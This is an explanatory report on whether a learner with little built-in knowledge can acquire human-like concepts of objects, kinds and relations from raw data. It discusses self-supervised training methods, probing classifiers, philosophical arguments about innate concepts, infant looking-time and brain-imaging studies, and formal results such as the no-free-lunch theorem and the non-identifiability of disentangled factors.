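# Can a blank-slate learner acquire human-like concepts of entities and relations from unstructured data?

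## What exactly is being asked?

People take the world to consist of distinct things that last, belong to kinds and stand in relations to one another. Philosophers and psychologists have long disputed how much of this picture comes from experience and how much is built into the mind. Machine learning lets researchers test part of this experimentally, because they can choose what a learner starts with, control what data it receives and then examine its internal workings. The question is whether a learner with little built-in knowledge, given only raw images, video, sound or text, comes to represent the world in roughly the way people do.

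A network whose only input is pictures of a kitchen receives each picture as an array of numbers. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar et al., 2026), for instance, uses colour video frames of 256 by 256 pixels for training and cuts each frame into squares of 8 by 8. Each frame therefore contains about 197,000 numbers in 1,024 squares, and no number is labelled as part of a mug. A person looking at the same picture finds a particular mug, knows what kind of thing it is, and notices that it stands on the table. Does anything inside the network come to stand for "the mug", for "a mug", or for "the mug is on the table"?

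A network can have one of these abilities without the others. It might distinguish pictures with mugs from pictures without them, but fail to represent two mugs on one table as separate objects. Or it might represent them as separate objects without treating them as the same kind of thing. It might also appear to recognize the relation "on the table" only because the mugs in its pictures are almost always on tables.

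### Entities, relations and concepts

The kitchen pictures are unstructured data, meaning raw input without labels that mark objects, kinds or relations. The word "unstructured" is a little misleading, because the pictures are full of regularities. Neighbouring pixels, for example, tend to have similar values. But the pictures come with no description of these regularities.

An entity here is an individual thing that a learner keeps distinct from other things and follows through change. A mug, for example, remains the same mug when someone fills it or turns its handle to the wall. This definition is stricter than the one Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) give in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, where anything that has attributes can count as an entity, for example a stone, which has a certain size and mass. It is harder to say where one thing stops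 and the next begins. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that the notion of an object depends on context and task, and that it is hard to define formally even for a tree, a hole or a river. Whether the mug's handle or the tea in it counts as an object can likewise vary, so any score for "finding the objects" in a picture takes somebody's answer as the standard.

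A relation is a property of two or more entities together. Battaglia and colleagues give "same size as" and "heavier than" as examples, and note that some relations depend on the surroundings. For example, a stone falls with greater acceleration than a feather in air, but not in a vacuum. Relations also require each entity to be in the right role, since "the mug is on the table" and "the table is on the mug" contain the same entities and the same relation. A similar difficulty arises for single properties. Greff and colleagues imagine a network with one unit each for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple and a green pear shown together activate all four units, exactly as a green apple and a red pear would, so the activity doesn't show which colour belongs to which fruit. The network lacks object binding, which means representing which features belong to the same object.

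*Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) describes concepts as "the building blocks of thoughts", and categorisation, inference, memory and learning all depend on them. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. This report uses "concept" to mean a reusable representation that applies to many instances and supports inference about new ones. A representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a network encodes an input. Someone with the concept of a mug can look at an unfamiliar one and infer that it will hold coffee.

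### Why no learner is literally blank

"Blank slate" translates the Latin *tabula rasa*, a wax tablet smoothed for fresh writing, and John Locke's comparison of the mind to white paper gave the idea its modern form. A literally blank slate could not learn, because many generalisations can fit the same data. If three data points lie on a straight line, for example, the line fits them, but so do infinitely many curves that pass through the same points and differ between them. To settle on one, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well.

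*Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) gives a formal version, which follows the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. For a learning algorithm A with training data D, the inductive bias is a minimal set of assumptions B such that, for any case x,

(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ A(x, D).

In words, the assumptions (B), the data and the case together logically entail the algorithm's prediction. Without B, the data entail no prediction for a case outside them. In practice nobody can write out B for a large neural network. It is spread across the architecture, the training objective and the optimisation procedure, and Battaglia and colleagues stress that such assumptions need not be explicit anywhere.

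Philosophers make the same point about people. Margolis and Laurence argue in *In Defense of Nativism* that something has to explain why people learn about the world and rocks don't. Both sides in the dispute over innateness usually take that something to be innate. Margolis and Laurence cite W. V. Quine's remark that even the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". The two sides disagree about whether a few general-purpose mechanisms are enough or people need many specialised ones.

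Aw and colleagues draw a useful distinction between innate learning machinery (objectives, architectures, programs) and innate content (representational primitives and concepts). Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, observes that nativists have often placed much of the innate endowment in learning mechanisms rather than in specific knowledge. A blank slate, in the sense worth testing, has innate machinery but no innate content, so it starts without concepts or beliefs about its domain.

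The boundary between machinery and content is not perfectly sharp. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter at every position in an image. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) describes Yann LeCun's 1989 experiments, in which a network wired this way learned to recognise handwritten digits more accurately than a simpler network without that wiring. The wiring contains no digits or objects, so it counts as machinery. But it builds in two assumptions about images, that nearby pixels matter to one another and that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in another. These assumptions hold for photographs but not for a spreadsheet whose columns have been shuffled. Machinery can therefore carry some information about the data, as content does, so learners can be more or less blank.

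### Learning without labels

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplying each by an adjustable number called a weight, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function to the next layer. The weights usually start at random values. During training a program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with a target, and computes a single number, the loss, that grows with the error. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction of change that would lower the loss, and the program moves each weight a small step that way:

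new weight = old weight − (step size) × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight).

The program repeats this over many examples. In supervised learning, the targets are labels that people supply, such as "mug" or "no mug". In self-supervised learning, the targets come from the data itself. Four self-supervised methods matter most.

Language models learn by next-token prediction. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If "table" comes after "she put the mug on the", the loss is 0.69 if the network gave "table" a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Encoding something about where people put mugs will lower a network's loss, but merely picking up which words tend to follow which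 will also lower it, up to a point.

Masked autoencoders fill in missing pixels. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide about 75% of an image's patches at random. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a smaller decoder takes the encoder's output, along with placeholders for the gaps, and outputs pixels. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) explains that the error is measured only on the hidden patches, so copying the visible ones doesn't reduce it. The survey also notes that BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words, typically hides only 15% of its input, and that images needed far larger gaps before the task produced features that tracked meaning. But because the target is raw pixels, a mistake in the grain of the table can add as much to the error as a mistake in the handle of the mug.

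Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, try to avoid this problem by predicting the hidden part's representation instead of its pixels. In V-JEPA, the video version that *MJEPA* (2026) builds on, one encoder processes the visible parts of a clip and a second encoder processes the whole clip. A predictor takes the first encoder's output and the positions of the gaps, and the loss is the absolute difference between its prediction and the second encoder's output at those positions. The second encoder's weights are a running average of the first's. The target can now leave out details such as wood grain, but it can also leave out everything else. If both encoders gave the same output for every clip, the prediction would be perfect, but the outputs would contain no information about the clips. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) identifies the asymmetry between the two encoders,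 in which the second receives no direct gradient updates, as central to preventing this collapse.

Even when its representations don't collapse, a network trained with the JEPA loss can take shortcuts. The loss requires only that the visible part be enough to predict the target, so where low-level regularities are enough, the network may learn nothing more. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (2026) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on the finished representations to sort photographs into 100 categories. With the same form of loss, hiding solid blocks instead of scattered patches during training raised the classifier's accuracy from 40.8% to 64.3%.

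The remaining recipe trains a network to match altered views of one image. In DINO, as *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes it, a "teacher" network receives large crops that cover at least half the picture, while a "student" network receives both those and smaller crops. Training pushes the student's output for one crop towards the teacher's output for a different crop. *DINOv3* (2025) applies self-supervised training of this kind to models and datasets ten times larger than before. The loss favours whatever survives the cropping, which might equally be the mug or a summary of the whole scene ("kitchen, morning light"). Whoever designs the alterations also partly determines what the network can ignore without increasing the loss.

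None of these losses has a term for objects, kinds or relations. If a network learns to represent them, it does so because they help with prediction or matching. Whether they help enough for a network to learn them is an empirical question.

### Decoding, use and human likeness

Suppose the kitchen network has finished training. The claim that it "has the concept of a mug" might mean that an observer can decode the presence of a mug from its internal activity, that the network itself uses that information, or that it organises and extends the concept as people do. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others.

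The standard tool for decoding is the probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. The researcher runs pictures labelled by whether they show a mug through the network without changing it, records one layer's activity for each picture, and trains the probe to predict the label from that activity. If the probe does well on pictures outside its training set, the layer carries information about mugs, in the information-theoretic sense that knowing its activity reduces uncertainty about the label.

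A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network learned to represent it. The pixels already carry the information, and a network with random weights may pass much of it along. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded substantial information from random features, so a probe's accuracy means little without such a baseline. The probe may also do the learning itself. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, tested for this by giving probes randomly assigned labels that they could get right only by memorising. They then subtracted accuracy on this control task from accuracy on the real one. Linear probes tended to do well on this measure, while more complex probes often had high accuracy but a small difference. There is a reasonable argument that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. That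 seems right, but a simple probe is better for testing whether the network has put the information into a form its own later layers could use.

A successful probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true from false statements using the activity of the language model LLaMA. The probes worked until they were given negated statements, when their accuracy collapsed, in some cases to below chance, so they were probably not detecting truth. A "mug" probe might likewise be detecting curved white surfaces near kettles. A failed probe does not show that the network doesn't represent the property, because a different probe might succeed. The experimenter also chooses the property in advance and supplies the labels, so an ordinary probe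 for mugs cannot reveal that the network sorts the kitchen into categories nobody thought to label.

To test whether the network also uses the information, researchers alter or erase the relevant activity and check how the output changes. The results have been mixed. Belinkov describes work by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for subject-verb number agreement to adjust a language model's activity and found that the model did better on sentences designed to test agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a model's representations and found that losing properties that probes read easily could do little damage to the model's word predictions. So a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information, and each case needs its own test. Yetman adds that the change in behaviour has to fit the supposed content. If erasing "mug" activity impairs predictions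 about mugs, that is evidence of use, but if it impairs only predictions about curtains, the label was wrong.

Behaviour alone is weaker evidence, though not worthless. Yetman imagines a driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point. An observer who sees only that she arrived cannot tell whether she has a map or followed a rule, such as "take every right turn", that happens to work in that town. Blocking a few streets would help, and good behavioural tests of networks similarly change the conditions that a shortcut relies on.

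Human likeness is the most demanding of the claims. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) collects findings on what people do with concepts. Three-year-olds can learn the meaning of a new word from one example. Children who learn that dogs bark expect other animals of the same kind to make the same sound. People also combine concepts freely, and can picture a cow with pink zebra stripes without having seen one. A network could pass the tests for decoding and use without doing any of this. Greff and colleagues quote a description of one supposed object detector in a vision network as "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". A similar detector for glazed ceramic would let a probe find mugs, and the network might well rely on it, but it would miss a tin mug and respond to a bathroom tile. A network might also group mugs with door handles and hammers as things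 a hand can close around, which is a good concept but not the one people call "mug".

What counts as "human-like" also depends on the age of the human. Infants of about five months already seem to expect a hidden object to go on existing, according to the developmental studies that Greff and colleagues cite, while concepts of general relations such as "same" and "causes" develop as children grow. A network that can track a mug hidden behind a cereal box but has no general concept of "same" would fall well short of an adult, though it might compare quite well with a baby.

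## Why have some argued that experience alone cannot supply these concepts?

Nativists hold that people could not get concepts such as object, cause and number from experience unless they began with some of those concepts, or with mechanisms specialised for acquiring them. Empiricists think that the senses and a few general-purpose learning abilities are enough. Some nativist arguments apply to any learner. If one of these is sound, a blank-slate learner will fail to acquire the concepts however much data it receives. Other arguments are about human infants, and they leave open whether a machine could succeed.

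### Locke, Leibniz and Kant

John Locke argued in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that all our ideas come from sensation or from reflection on our own minds. Buckner (2023) stresses in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* that Locke's slate is blank only in content, because Locke credits people with inborn faculties for receiving, remembering and combining ideas. Leibniz replied in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, finished in about 1704, that the senses give us only particular instances, and that no number of instances can show that something must be so. Because we do know some necessary truths, for example in mathematics, he concluded that part of our knowledge must have another source.

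Leibniz's point matters more for mathematics than for concepts of everyday objects. Someone can expect a mug to stay on the table without knowing that it must stay there. A learner could have a good concept of an object while treating everything it knows about objects as very reliable but not necessary.

Immanuel Kant's argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) goes further, because it is about the ordinary experience of things and events. Someone looking over a house sees the roof and then the ground floor. Someone watching a ship drift downstream sees it higher up the river and then lower down. In both cases one perception follows another, but we take the parts of the house to exist together and the positions of the ship to come one after the other. The argument runs roughly as follows:

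1. People experience events as having an order of their own, distinct from the order of their perceptions.
2. Perceptions by themselves have only their own order, and that is a succession for the house as well as for the ship.
3. To attribute the succession to the ship, a person has to think of the later state as following the earlier one according to a rule, which is to apply the concept of cause.
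4. So the experience of events presupposes the concept of cause, and people cannot have got the concept from that experience.

Kant argues similarly about substance. He holds that a person can see that one thing has changed, rather than vanished and been replaced by another, only by treating something as lasting through the change.

The doubtful step is from "presupposes" to "cannot have got from". Even if the first three premises are true, they show only that a learner without the concept of cause doesn't yet have experience of events in Kant's sense, and it may still have input. Suppose a network receives the camera's movements along with its pictures. Moving the camera back up brings the roof back into view, but no movement of the camera puts the ship back upstream. The network could learn to treat the two sequences differently because that improves its predictions, and it would then acquire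 the concept and the experience together. Kant himself denied that concepts like cause are innate. In a 1790 reply to the philosopher Johann Eberhard, he wrote that people acquire them and that only the ground of this acquisition is innate.

History also gives us reason to be careful about declaring a concept indispensable. Buckner recounts that Kant took absolute simultaneity to follow from our conception of space and time. Albert Einstein, who had been reading David Hume, reasoned that if even this concept came from experience, it might fail in extreme conditions, such as speeds near that of light.

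### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept

Jerry Fodor's argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) would rule out most concept learning altogether. It can be put like this:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what falls under it and to test that hypothesis against examples.
2. A learner can form hypotheses only out of concepts it already has.
3. The correct hypothesis must contain either the concept itself or simpler concepts that define it.
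4. Most everyday concepts have no definition in simpler terms.
5. So nobody learns most everyday concepts.

A child trying to learn what mugs are needs to arrive at the hypothesis "these things are mugs", but she can't think it without the concept of a mug. The hypothesis "these things are cylindrical drinking vessels with handles" uses simpler concepts, but it excludes square mugs and mugs whose handles have snapped off.

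Fodor accepted that his argument would make even concepts such as carburettor and quark innate, which many readers have taken as a sign that one of its premises is false. Buckner thinks Fodor was partly "trolling everyone", and offers a milder reading in which the mind starts with a stock of symbols that experience can trigger, and the learner then attaches knowledge to each one. The innate symbols contain no information about carburettors, so an empiricist can accept them without giving up much.

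Deep learning casts doubt on the first premise. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, points out that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, scores a network on individual examples and doesn't require anyone to specify a set of hypotheses in advance. A mug detector can form through thousands of small adjustments, none of which amounts to adopting a hypothesis about mugs. A defender of Fodor could answer that the architecture determines in advance every function the network could compute, so the right hypothesis was already there as one possible setting of the weights. But this confuses what a system could come to represent with what it represents now.

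Susan Carey accepts a good deal of innate structure but rejects Fodor's conclusion. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) she argues that children build some concepts they could not have defined using their earlier ones, and her main example is the whole numbers. Children first memorise "one, two, three, four" as a string of sounds. Over many months they attach meanings to the first few words, helped by an early ability to track three or four things at once. They then notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one thing, and extend this to the rest of the list. The words act as placeholders that get their meanings partly from their positions in the list, so a child can start using the word "seven" without having the concept.

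Lance Rips and colleagues objected in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap* (2006) that the child's evidence fits other number systems equally well, including one that eventually loops back to its start like the hours on a clock. This is a good objection to the claim that the list and a few examples are enough. It shows that the learner also needs a bias towards the endless sequence, but a learner can have that bias without an innate concept of number.

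### The poverty of the stimulus

A more modest argument grants that learning is possible and claims that the input is too thin for it. Sloutsky (2010), in *Mechanisms of Cognitive Development*, sets out the form of this "poverty of the stimulus" argument:

1. Correct generalisations require many constraints.
2. The environment provides few of them.
3. So the constraints that make correct generalisation possible do not come from the environment.

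Noam Chomsky's application of this argument to grammar is the best known. English-speaking children learn to turn "the dog is hungry" into "is the dog hungry?". They might do this by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" that belongs to the main clause. The two rules give different results only for sentences such as "the dog that is barking is hungry", where the first rule produces the ungrammatical "is the dog that barking is hungry?". Chomsky held that children don't hear the complex sentences they would need to choose between such rules. Parents also don't usually tell children which sentences are ungrammatical. In 1990, Rochel Gelman applied the argument outside language, arguing, for example, that nothing in a child's surroundings supports the conclusion that the integers never end.

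Sloutsky accepts the argument as valid but asks how anyone knows the second premise is true. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, cites several researchers who examined collections of real speech and concluded that children's input is richer than Chomsky supposed. Alison Gopnik and other psychologists add that evidence can favour one hypothesis without ruling out its rivals. A learner that reasons by probabilities can weigh the hypotheses and revise those weights as data comes in. This is true, but such a learner needs starting probabilities, which are themselves constraints.

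Some of the constraints a learner brings to a new problem may have been learned from earlier ones. In a paper that Sloutsky introduces, Charles Kemp, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum model a learner that faces a series of similar causal problems. From several cases in which a drug had a side effect in a person, it learns the general schema that drugs have side effects on people, and it can then learn about a new drug from a handful of observations. Anyone who tested the learner only on the new drug might conclude that its knowledge of the schema was innate.

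Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than most nativists want. Every learner needs an inductive bias, so some constraints do not come from the environment, but these could be as general as a preference for simple rules. To conclude that principles about number or objects are innate, nativists also need to claim that no such general bias is enough.

The grammar debate is also an uncertain guide to the debate about objects. Nick Chater and Morten Christiansen argue that languages have adapted to their learners, because each generation passes on what it was able to learn. A child's wild guesses about grammar therefore tend to be right, since earlier children guessed the same way. Physical objects have not adapted to children's guesses about how they move, so this argument does not extend to them. Chater and Christiansen accept that evolution may have produced dedicated mechanisms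 for vision and the control of movement, but they think this is highly implausible for language.

### What young infants expect of objects

The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants construct the concept of an object by handling things. If so, the concept could not begin to form before skilled reaching, which comes some time after four to six months, and would be complete only in the second year, when children search systematically for hidden toys. To test younger infants, psychologists measure how long they look at things. Infants look less at a display as it repeats, and look longer again when something seems new.

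*Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (Kellman and Spelke, 1983) used this method with four-month-olds. In the best-known display, a box hid the middle of a rod, leaving only the top and bottom visible. Once the infants had lost interest, they saw either one complete rod or two pieces with a gap where the box had been. If they had taken the visible parts for one object, the two pieces should have looked new. Smith and colleagues (2003) report that infants who had seen the two ends move sideways together looked longer at the broken rod.

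The infants did not use all the cues that adults do. *Gestalt relations and object perception* reports that when the ends of a partly hidden object stayed still, the infants' looking suggested neither that they saw one object nor that they saw two, even if the object was uniform in colour and symmetrical. At four months, infants seem to rely much more on whether parts move together than on matching colour or aligned edges.

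In *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants* (1985), Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested whether infants expect a completely hidden object to go on existing. They first showed infants a screen that lay flat on a table and swung up and over through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. After the infants had tired of this, the experimenters put a box in the screen's path. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where the box would have blocked it. In the other, an experimenter secretly removed the box and the screen swung the full 180 degrees. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already tired of that movement. Researchers now run similar violation-of-expectation tests on networks trained on video.

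Results like these led Carey and Spelke to propose core knowledge, a set of innate systems that each deal with one part of the world. Cain reports that Carey counts three (objects, agents and number), while Spelke counts six, with separate systems for places, the forms of things and social beings. Each system turns perceptual information into something more abstract, such as the representation of a body that persists while out of sight. An evolutionary argument also supports core knowledge. Learning takes time and can be dangerous, so natural selection might well have built in knowledge of whatever has stayed the same throughout our history and matters for survival.

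Carey also thinks that concepts like object and cause are too abstract to define in sensory terms. She is probably right that no such definition exists, but a learner doesn't need a definition to acquire a concept. The features that a trained network computes from pixels seldom have sensory definitions either.

The infant results are less secure than they once looked. Alan Slater and colleagues reported in 1996 that newborns respond to a partly hidden moving rod as if it were two unconnected pieces. Something therefore changes between birth and four months, though it might be infants' sensitivity to motion rather than their knowledge of objects. Scott Johnson proposes that infants at first need several cues at once, including a narrow gap, aligned edges and common motion, and gradually learn to manage without them.

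Long looking is also ambiguous because an infant may just prefer how one display looks. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured infants' pupil size instead. It found evidence of expectations about hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10 months, even though the 10-month-olds were much older than the infants in the screen experiment. One null result from a new test does not overturn decades of positive results, but it does suggest that whatever expectations five-month-olds have are fragile or appear only under favourable conditions.

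### Categories in the brain at two months

Brain imaging avoids some of the problems with looking times, and researchers can now use it with very young infants. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, scanned 130 awake two-month-olds with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity. They analyzed data from 101 of the infants, excluding the rest because of head movement and other problems. The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees, towels and shopping carts. The researchers compared the activity patterns for every pair of pictures to test whether pictures from the same category produced more similar patterns than pictures from different categories.

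They did, in a region on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise things. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for size, elongation, colour and compactness. Activity in the same region also differed between animate and inanimate things. The correlation between the pattern of similarities in this region and a simple animate–inanimate division was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. A neighbouring region on the side of the brain, which in adults responds more to intact objects than to scrambled ones, showed no such organisation in the infants.

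Two design choices slightly bias the comparison towards adults. The researchers selected the pictures partly because they produced strong, easily separable responses in adult brains. They also counted rubber ducks as animate because brain responses at every age grouped them that way. Neither choice explains why the categories would appear in infants at all. However, the finding concerns categories, not individual things that persist or stand in relations. O'Doherty told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that she would like to investigate how long infants remember objects and whether they recognise relationships between items from different categories.

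Such early categories may still be learned, since a baby who is awake for eight hours a day has had nearly 500 hours of visual experience by two months, and some learning may even happen before birth. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether infants learn the categories quickly or whether biology sets them up. They suspect that both contribute, since two-month-olds see blurrily and have poor colour vision. Late onset is also ambiguous, because adolescents do not learn puberty from experience even though it begins after a dozen years of it.

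The study's comparison with neural networks doesn't show whether the infants learned these features either. A network trained on images matched the infants' brain responses better than the same network with random weights, and training without labels produced a broadly similar match. So visual input contains enough regularity for some learner to acquire features like those in an infant's brain. The infants might have acquired them in the same way, or evolution might have arrived at similar features and built them in. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to control what the learner sees, as they have done with newborn chicks and can do much more thoroughly with machines.

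### Innate concepts or innate machinery?

Nativists and empiricists both accept that the mind has innate machinery, but they disagree about how specialised it is and whether any concepts come with it. In a 2015 paper that Buckner quotes, Laurence and Margolis list the domains nativists propose, including objects, number, disease, tools and kinship. A mechanism in a frog that responds only to flies would be highly specialised, while a memory that can store anything would be highly general. Core knowledge of objects falls somewhere in between, because almost everything a person sees or touches involves objects.

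Jeffrey Elman and colleagues had already distinguished three kinds of innateness in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996). Genes might specify representations, in the sense of particular patterns of connections in the cortex, or only an architecture, or only the timing of development. Elman and colleagues thought innate representations were rare, partly because the cortex is so flexible. When surgeons redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, it came to respond to visual patterns. The distinction matters for the kitchen network of the previous section because a learner with an innate architecture and schedule but no innate representations still counts as a blank slate.

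Laurence and Margolis reply that this flexibility has limits. In people blind from birth, parts of the visual cortex still respond differently to living and non-living things, a division that is hard to attribute to visual experience. In *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), they defend concept nativism, though not Fodor's version, using several kinds of evidence, including early development, the abilities of other animals and how readily some creatures learn particular things, such as a fear of snakes. Together, these make a better case than early onset alone. But the case concerns how people and animals actually develop, so it puts no limit on what a machine could learn.

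Buckner defends what he calls origin empiricism, which requires only that the mind's first ideas come from experience. He complains that critics test deep learning against a much cruder doctrine. Gary Marcus, for instance, writes

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where *a* stands for algorithms, *r* for formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. Marcus takes the empiricist to set *r* and *k* to zero and *a* close to zero. Buckner would keep *k* free of innate concepts but allow general faculties such as memory and imagination. He proposes to turn the old dispute into an experiment, by building some systems with innate abstract knowledge and others with only general capacities, then comparing them.

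Rothschild argues that deep learning has defeated one old argument for nativism but has not shown that empiricism is true. The argument, which he traces from Plato's *Meno* to Fodor, held that nativism must be true because no workable account of learning was available. Now the same error-driven adjustment of weights produces systems that use language, generate images and play games. But systems that share a learning rule can each have structure suited to their own domain, as convolutional networks do for images. Rothschild therefore disagrees with strong empiricist readings of Buckner's evidence, since a general learning mechanism doesn't show that the whole learner is general. He also notes that deep networks still do not recover Newton's laws from observations of bodies that obey them.

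### Should engineers build the concepts in?

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argued that machines need intuitive theories of physics and psychology, similar to those developmental psychologists attribute to infants. They argued that machines also need the ability to build causal models and combine known parts into new concepts. One example was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. After training on the equivalent of about 924 hours of play, a leading network still scored far below people who had practised for about two hours. Unlike the network, people start the game already knowing about objects and goals.

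The gap in efficiency has since narrowed. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, a system that plays 26 Atari games after two hours of experience with each and exceeds the human score on the median game. It learns its own model of each game and has no built-in theory of objects. General-purpose learning can therefore be much more efficient than the 2017 comparison suggested, at least in small artificial worlds. However, a high score doesn't show that the system represents the floes as objects.

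Lake and colleagues took no position on whether children are born with their intuitive theories or learn them very early. They said the important thing for a machine is to have such theories already when it meets a new task. In their reply, *Building Machines That Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017), Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind agreed that machines need rich internal models but argued that machines should learn them, with as little as possible built in by hand. Hand-built concepts reduce the data a machine needs when they fit the task, but their designers have to know in advance which ones will fit.

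Whether infants learn the concept of an object or are born with it doesn't settle whether to build it into a machine. Even if infants learn it within weeks, an engineer might build it in to save time. If infants are born with it, a machine might still be able to learn it from far more video than any infant sees.

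## What can be proved about learning concepts from unlabelled data?

More video helps a learner only if it is relevant to the choice the learner has to make. One problem is generalising from cases the learner has seen to cases it hasn't. A second problem would remain even if it had seen every case, because different sets of hidden factors can produce exactly the same pictures. Mathematicians have proved results about both problems.

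### No free lunch

Suppose a learner knows two yes-or-no facts about each thing, whether it has a handle and whether it holds liquid, and has to work out which things are mugs. There are four combinations of facts, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules (Boolean functions, in mathematical terms). The learner has found that things with both features are mugs and that things with neither are not. Four rules fit what it has seen:

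| Handle? | Holds liquid? | Seen so far | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | mug | mug | mug | mug | mug |
| no | no | not a mug | not a mug | not a mug | not a mug | not a mug |
| yes | no | – | mug | mug | not a mug | not a mug |
| no | yes | – | mug | not a mug | mug | not a mug |

If the learner guesses "not a mug" for both unseen combinations, it gets neither right under rule A, one right under B or C, and both right under D. That averages one out of two, and so does every other pair of guesses. David Wolpert proved a general version of this result, known as the "no free lunch" theorem, in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples when all yes-or-no problems count equally.

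People often cite the theorem to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specially built learner, which would support nativism. Goldblum and colleagues reply that almost none of the problems Wolpert averages over resemble real ones. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A string of random bits has less than a one in 500,000 chance of having a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. Real data have programs much shorter than the data themselves. For example, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections into far less space than random labels would take.

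Networks are also biased towards simple functions, even before training. Language models with random weights generated repetitive sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1 far more often than irregular ones. In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as flight delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on them. The network generalised well even though its built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related was useless here. They attribute nearly all of this success to the network's bias towards simple functions.

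This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem shows that learners need specialised knowledge, since a preference for simplicity is a very general bias. But what is simple for a network may not be simple for a person, and a detector for glazed ceramic might well be simpler than one for mugs. The reply is also about prediction, and a learner could predict every picture perfectly and still divide up the world in a way no person would recognise.

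### Two descriptions of the same pictures

Imagine a program that makes pictures of mugs. For each picture it draws two numbers, s for size and h for hue, independently from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). It then passes them to a drawing routine. The learner sees only the pictures. Now define two new numbers:

a = (s + h)/√2  and  b = (h − s)/√2.

This amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. Both a and b have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. They are jointly Gaussian with covariance (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent. So (a, b) has the same distribution as (s, h).

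A different program could therefore sample a and b, compute s = (a − b)/√2 and h = (a + b)/√2, and pass those to the same drawing routine. It would produce each picture as often as the original does, so no number of pictures can show which program made them. The original program's basic factors are size and hue, while the new program's are two blends of them, and changing either blend changes both the size and the hue of the mug.

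In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) prove that the same problem arises for any number of factors and almost any distribution. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) consist of two or more independent factors with joint density p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible values of z onto itself, such that

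1. f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
2. ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point u.

Under condition 2, changing any one of the original factors changes all of the new ones. A representation is "disentangled" when it represents each hidden factor in a separate part. If a network's representation is disentangled with respect to z, it is completely entangled with respect to f(z), and both sets of factors fit the data equally well. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues stress that this holds even with infinite data.

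The proof reduces every case to the Gaussian one by converting each factor to a percentile and then to the matching value on the bell curve. It then rotates these values and reverses the conversions. For example, a mug at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for hue has Gaussian values of 1 and 0. The rotation turns these into 0.71 and −0.71, which correspond to the 76th and 24th percentiles.

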